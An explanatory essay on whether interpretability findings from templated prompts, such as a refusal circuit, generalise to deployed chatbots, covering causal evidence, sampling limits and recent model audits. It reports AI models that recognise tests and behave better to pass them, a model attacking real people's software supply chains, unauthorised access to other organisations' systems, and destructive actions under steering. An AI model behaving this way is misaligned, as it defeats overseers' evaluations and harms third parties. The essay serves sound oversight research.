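Suppose researchers want to know why a chatbot refuses harmful requests. They write a template, "Can you help me ___? Answer Yes or No", fill the slot with harmful and harmless activities, and find a circuit that carries the difference between "No" and "Yes". The company behind the chatbot then strengthens this circuit, expecting the chatbot to refuse more harmful requests from the public. The experiment didn't include any of those requests, so the company is relying on untested assumptions.

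### Four claims about a circuit

The researchers could be making any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | For the refusal circuit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can compute something this way | These components can produce a "No" | An intervention with the predicted effect on at least one prompt, and checks that the patch didn't create the mechanism |
| It does so on this template | They produce the "No" when the slot contains a harmful activity | Faithfulness on new prompts from the template, with both noising and denoising, including the worst cases |
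| It does so whenever the task arises | They produce refusals of harmful requests in general | Transfer tests on requests that people wrote independently of the template |
| Changing the circuit will change deployed behaviour | Strengthening them will make the chatbot refuse more harmful requests from the public | The same change to the deployed model, tested on a representative sample of real prompts, with scores for whole responses and side effects |

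Most circuit studies support a claim about a template. Nguyen and colleagues partly supported a broader claim about a task by disabling their reasoning heads on other datasets.

The claim about deployment could be true even if the claim about the task is false. A sedative can calm an anxious person even if the receptors it acts on had nothing to do with the anxiety. Similarly, strengthening some components could increase refusals even if the model normally refuses for other reasons. A company can test this directly without understanding the mechanism, but it needs to understand the mechanism to predict the effect on requests it hasn't tested.

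### What an intervention can establish

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts claims like these using a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence from one level can't establish a claim at a higher one:

- Association: do certain activations occur together with refusals? If they do, a researcher can predict refusals from them, but the model may not use them to refuse.
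- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If it does, the result holds for the prompts and the change that the researcher tested. Other components may also produce refusals, and the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? The answer applies to that run alone, unless the researcher also knows how the relevant parts of the model work together.

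Activation patching usually measures the average effect of an intervention over many prompts, which can hide opposite effects on different prompts. If an intervention raises the probability of refusal by 50 percentage points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 25 points on the rest, the average effect is a rise of 20 points. The conference summary of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* therefore warns that interventions support claims about cause and effect, but not necessarily predictions of what a model will do.

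Counterfactual claims are difficult in medicine because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, but still has to specify what stays fixed, because other components may compensate for the change. A claim like "The model would have refused if it had recognised the danger" also involves a concept, and a researcher may not know which activations correspond to that concept. The paper treats the question of when patching gives a true counterfactual answer as open.

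In a pilot study, the same researchers compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Papers commonly described patching results as "the" circuit or presented findings from one kind of prompt as general. The researchers blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable experiments.

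Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make a related criticism. They argue that a good faithfulness score supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which researchers should state. For activation patching, they list three:

- The chosen components include all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
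- The score reflects the property of interest.

They recommend that researchers test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. In their small, hand-picked sample of ten papers, none had a section listing its assumptions, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed assumptions in the main text.

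### From the template to the public

The company's reasoning about its refusal circuit has four premises:

1. The circuit is faithful on the template.
2. Real prompts engage the same mechanism.
3. The measured token tracks the behaviour of interest.
4. The intervention has no other important effects.

If all four premises are true, strengthening the circuit should make the deployed chatbot refuse more harmful requests. But if each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

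Faithfulness on the template is the easiest premise to check, but a single good score isn't enough. Seth and colleagues' refusal circuit did well on their main test but failed badly when they set everything outside it to zero. Other circuits might also pass that main test. The company can reasonably settle for a circuit that isn't the only possible one, as long as strengthening it increases refusals. But it should then test the strengthening itself, because doubling a component's output may have quite different effects from patching it.

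The premise that real prompts engage the same mechanism is much less well supported. Circuits often transfer poorly even between variants of a templated task. *Causality is Key* also cites work in which edits to a model stopped working when researchers paraphrased the prompt.

A newer problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and tentative, and the line may have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Still, a rigid template can also look like a test, so a circuit found with one might partly reflect how the model behaves when it recognises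 a test.

The best argument for applying template results to deployed models is that models reuse general mechanisms, such as the heads that detect repeated text. To test whether a model reuses a refusal circuit found with templates, researchers could collect harmful requests that real users wrote, disable the circuit, and see whether the refusals disappear. *Causality is Key* recommends the theory of transportability, which sets out when a causal effect measured in one population applies to another. A researcher using it would list the differences between the template and real requests, then work out which could affect the mechanism. If request length matters and spelling doesn't, the tests need to cover a range of lengths.

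A single token can also be a poor guide to behaviour. A chatbot might answer "No" to the template but help when someone asks for the same thing in an ordinary conversation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a similar mismatch in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people through their software supply chain. In simulated versions of the evaluation, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A circuit that fully explained the model's answer to that question might not explain the attack.

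One-token scores can still be useful if researchers validate them. They could apply many patches, measure each patch's effect on "No" versus "Yes", and have a judge rate the patched model's full responses. If the patches that raise the score for "No" also produce more refusals, the score is a reasonable substitute for measuring refusal directly. Haseeb and Tahir did something similar when they chose heads by an internal score and then checked the model's written answers.

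The company also has to consider what else the circuit does. Attention heads often serve several functions, so strengthening a few of them might make the chatbot refuse harmless questions about medicines or write worse code. Any useful intervention will probably have some side effects. Because most requests are harmless, even a small side effect can outweigh the benefit, so a defender's argument that side effects only need to be small and known may not be enough.

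Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the change raises the refusal rate for these from 90% to 95%. The chatbot then refuses 50 more harmful requests. If the change also makes it refuse an extra 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it wrongly refuses about 1,000 more of those. A template with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would make this tradeoff look far better.

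### From one model to another

Many template results have a further gap to cross, because they come from GPT-2 Small or Pythia rather than from a model that the public uses. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which parts of a finding might carry over to another model. He proposes five kinds of similarity:

| Similarity | What the two models would share |
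|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training when those components appear |
| Positional | The layers where they are, or their relative depth |
| Relational | How they interact with other components |
| Configurational | Their region or structure in the space of possible weights |

Trott regards functional similarity as the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit. Other kinds of similarity can strengthen the case. A claim such as "head 1 in layer 3 detects repeated names" is unlikely to be true of another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A claim that doesn't specify which head, such as "some head detects repeated names and passes the result to later heads", could be true of many models.

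He tested developmental and positional similarity using heads that attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each that differed only in their random starting point. He measured attention on ten English stories, so this part didn't need templates.

In all four model sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions were less consistent; in the smallest model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. In larger models, they emerged slightly earlier and more sharply, and the strongest heads attended more to the previous token.

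This is encouraging evidence that some simple components recur predictably. But Trott measured where the heads attended, not how they affected the output, and all the models belonged to one small family trained on the same data. A refusal circuit is more complicated and depends heavily on a company's later training, so its development may be much less regular.

One objection is that automated tools could find the circuit in every new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other. The objection is strong for a company testing its own chatbot, because it can repeat the experiment on the model it plans to release. Outside researchers often can't, so they depend more on findings that carry over from one model to another.

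### How many real prompts a test needs

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by testing the deployed model on real prompts. Suppose they draw 300 requests at random from its traffic and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent draws would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Researchers who see no failures in 300 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. In general, when no failures are seen, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of draws.

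A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 300 random requests would contain no failures 74% of the time. Researchers would need about 3 million random requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the sampled requests are independent and that the researchers recognise every failure. Three hundred requests from ten people provide less information than 300 from 300 different people. If the checker catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to about 2%. Future traffic may also differ from past traffic, especially if attackers look for weaknesses.

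Prompts from a template aren't random draws from real traffic, so 300 successes on them give no such limit. At most, they limit the failure rate among prompts that the template's program would generate. Suppose 0.1% of real requests resemble those prompts. The overall failure rate is:

overall rate = 0.001 × (rate on similar requests) + 0.999 × (rate on all other requests)

Even if the template showed that the first rate was exactly zero, the second could have any value, and generating a million more prompts from the same template wouldn't narrow it down.

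A defender of circuit research can answer that researchers look for mechanisms to predict cases that nobody has sampled. Engineers don't drive every possible lorry across a bridge before opening it, but they do need to know that the same physical laws and materials apply to each lorry. Similarly, predicting a language model's behaviour from a circuit requires real prompts to engage the same mechanism as templated ones, which researchers can test by sampling real prompts.

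Researchers could draw 300 harmful requests at random from real traffic and check whether the circuit found with the template accounts for the response to each one. If it did for all 300, they could be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of such requests. They would still need a way to recognise harmful requests and a faithfulness test that works on single prompts and long responses.

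Serious failures can be far too rare for a random sample of 300 to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and internal logs for cases like those the company had already found. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A random sample of 300 of these transcripts would have had about a one in 400,000 chance of including any of the four incidents.

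All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Rare failures may be concentrated in unusual circumstances like these, so researchers also need to search where they expect problems. Anthropic's first targeted search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

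### Internal evidence in recent audits

AI companies test their models before release and often publish the results in documents called system cards. Some of these tests now examine a model's activations on long, realistic tasks instead of templated sentences. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

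Anthropic's researchers found a direction in activation space associated with evaluation awareness and subtracted it while the model worked, a technique called steering. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Because the contrast was needed only to find the direction, the realistic tests didn't need matching token positions or one-token answers.

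The researchers changed the activations and the behaviour changed, so this is causal evidence that subtracting this direction increases misbehaviour in these tests. It doesn't establish that 8% is the rate among real users, or that reduced awareness was the only reason for the increase. Google DeepMind acknowledges that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out. Subtracting random vectors of the same size is one useful check.

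Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autoencoders' descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A description alone is correlational, because it reports what an activation seems to contain without changing it, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Such checks are also needed because Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions of this kind didn't help predict the effects of edits.

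Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of activations during training and a closer analysis of overly aggressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, one summary of the card's methods, Anthropic used gradients to pick out causally important sparse autoencoder features. Like attribution patching, this estimates a causal effect without measuring it directly.

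Another summary, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, describes steering experiments on the same model. Strengthening directions for positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening those for frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, destructive actions tended to follow stronger activations for positive emotions and weaker ones for negative emotions and caution.

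The steering results are causal evidence that the directions can affect behaviour, and the unsteered transcripts are correlational evidence that the directions vary in the expected way without intervention. Together they make a better case than either would alone. The correlation could still have another cause. For example, a task that seems easy might produce both relaxed activations and careless actions.

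An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings linked awareness to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

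The judge inferred the connection from readings, not from an intervention, although the scoring rule sounds causal. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Two models could both score 43% even if removing the awareness increased misconduct by 1 percentage point in one and by 30 in the other. Steering both models on the same transcripts would help distinguish them.

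These results matter because companies use audits to justify decisions about deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on its alignment assessment to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Realistic transcripts resemble deployment more closely than templates do, but the company still has to assume that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

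### Usefulness and understanding

The Sonnet 4.5 audit succeeded even though the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete. Google DeepMind's interpretability team concludes that researchers should judge their methods by results on proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and can be measured. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex methods only if the simple ones fail.

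The team bases this partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and now believes it would have progressed faster with practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on new kinds of data, but this was largely false. A high faithfulness score on IOI could mislead researchers in the same way if they never check whether the result helps with anything else.

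Proxy tasks have a problem similar to that of templates. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Causality is Key* argues that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out mechanisms that would also succeed there but fail in the situation that matters. Ruling them out requires some understanding of why the method works.

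Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also emphasise understanding, which they argue could let researchers predict problems before they occur. This requires interpretability claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In the online discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic cites Newton and Darwin to argue that researchers can rarely foresee the uses of a fundamental discovery. Another participant replies that most progress comes from smaller, practical steps.

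The two sides also disagree about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from when GPT-4 was a leading model, one participant argued that an explanation should account for about 99% of GPT-4's performance. By his rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. The missing part could then contain the abilities that made GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5.

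The other participant replied that the important differences might lie in a few crucial places, which a narrower explanation could cover. He cited a study of an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses copying. The study's explanation was tested on the full range of text, not just a template, and accounted for 77% of the head's effect. A more specific version accounted for only 30–40%.

Both sides of the disagreement could accept the same test, since Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism as a proxy task, and Lee and colleagues ask for predictive claims. Researchers with a refusal circuit could predict, before looking at the results, which real requests the chatbot will wrongly answer and how strengthening the circuit will change its responses. They could then compare their predictions from the circuit with those of someone who has only read the requests,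 and compare strengthening the circuit with simply telling the chatbot to be more careful.

If the simple methods did as well, the company would have little practical reason to use the circuit. Understanding the mechanism matters more for failures that ordinary tests can't reach, such as one that occurs once in ten million requests or only when the model doesn't detect a test. A prediction based on it might be the only warning of such a failure, but would also be the hardest kind to check.
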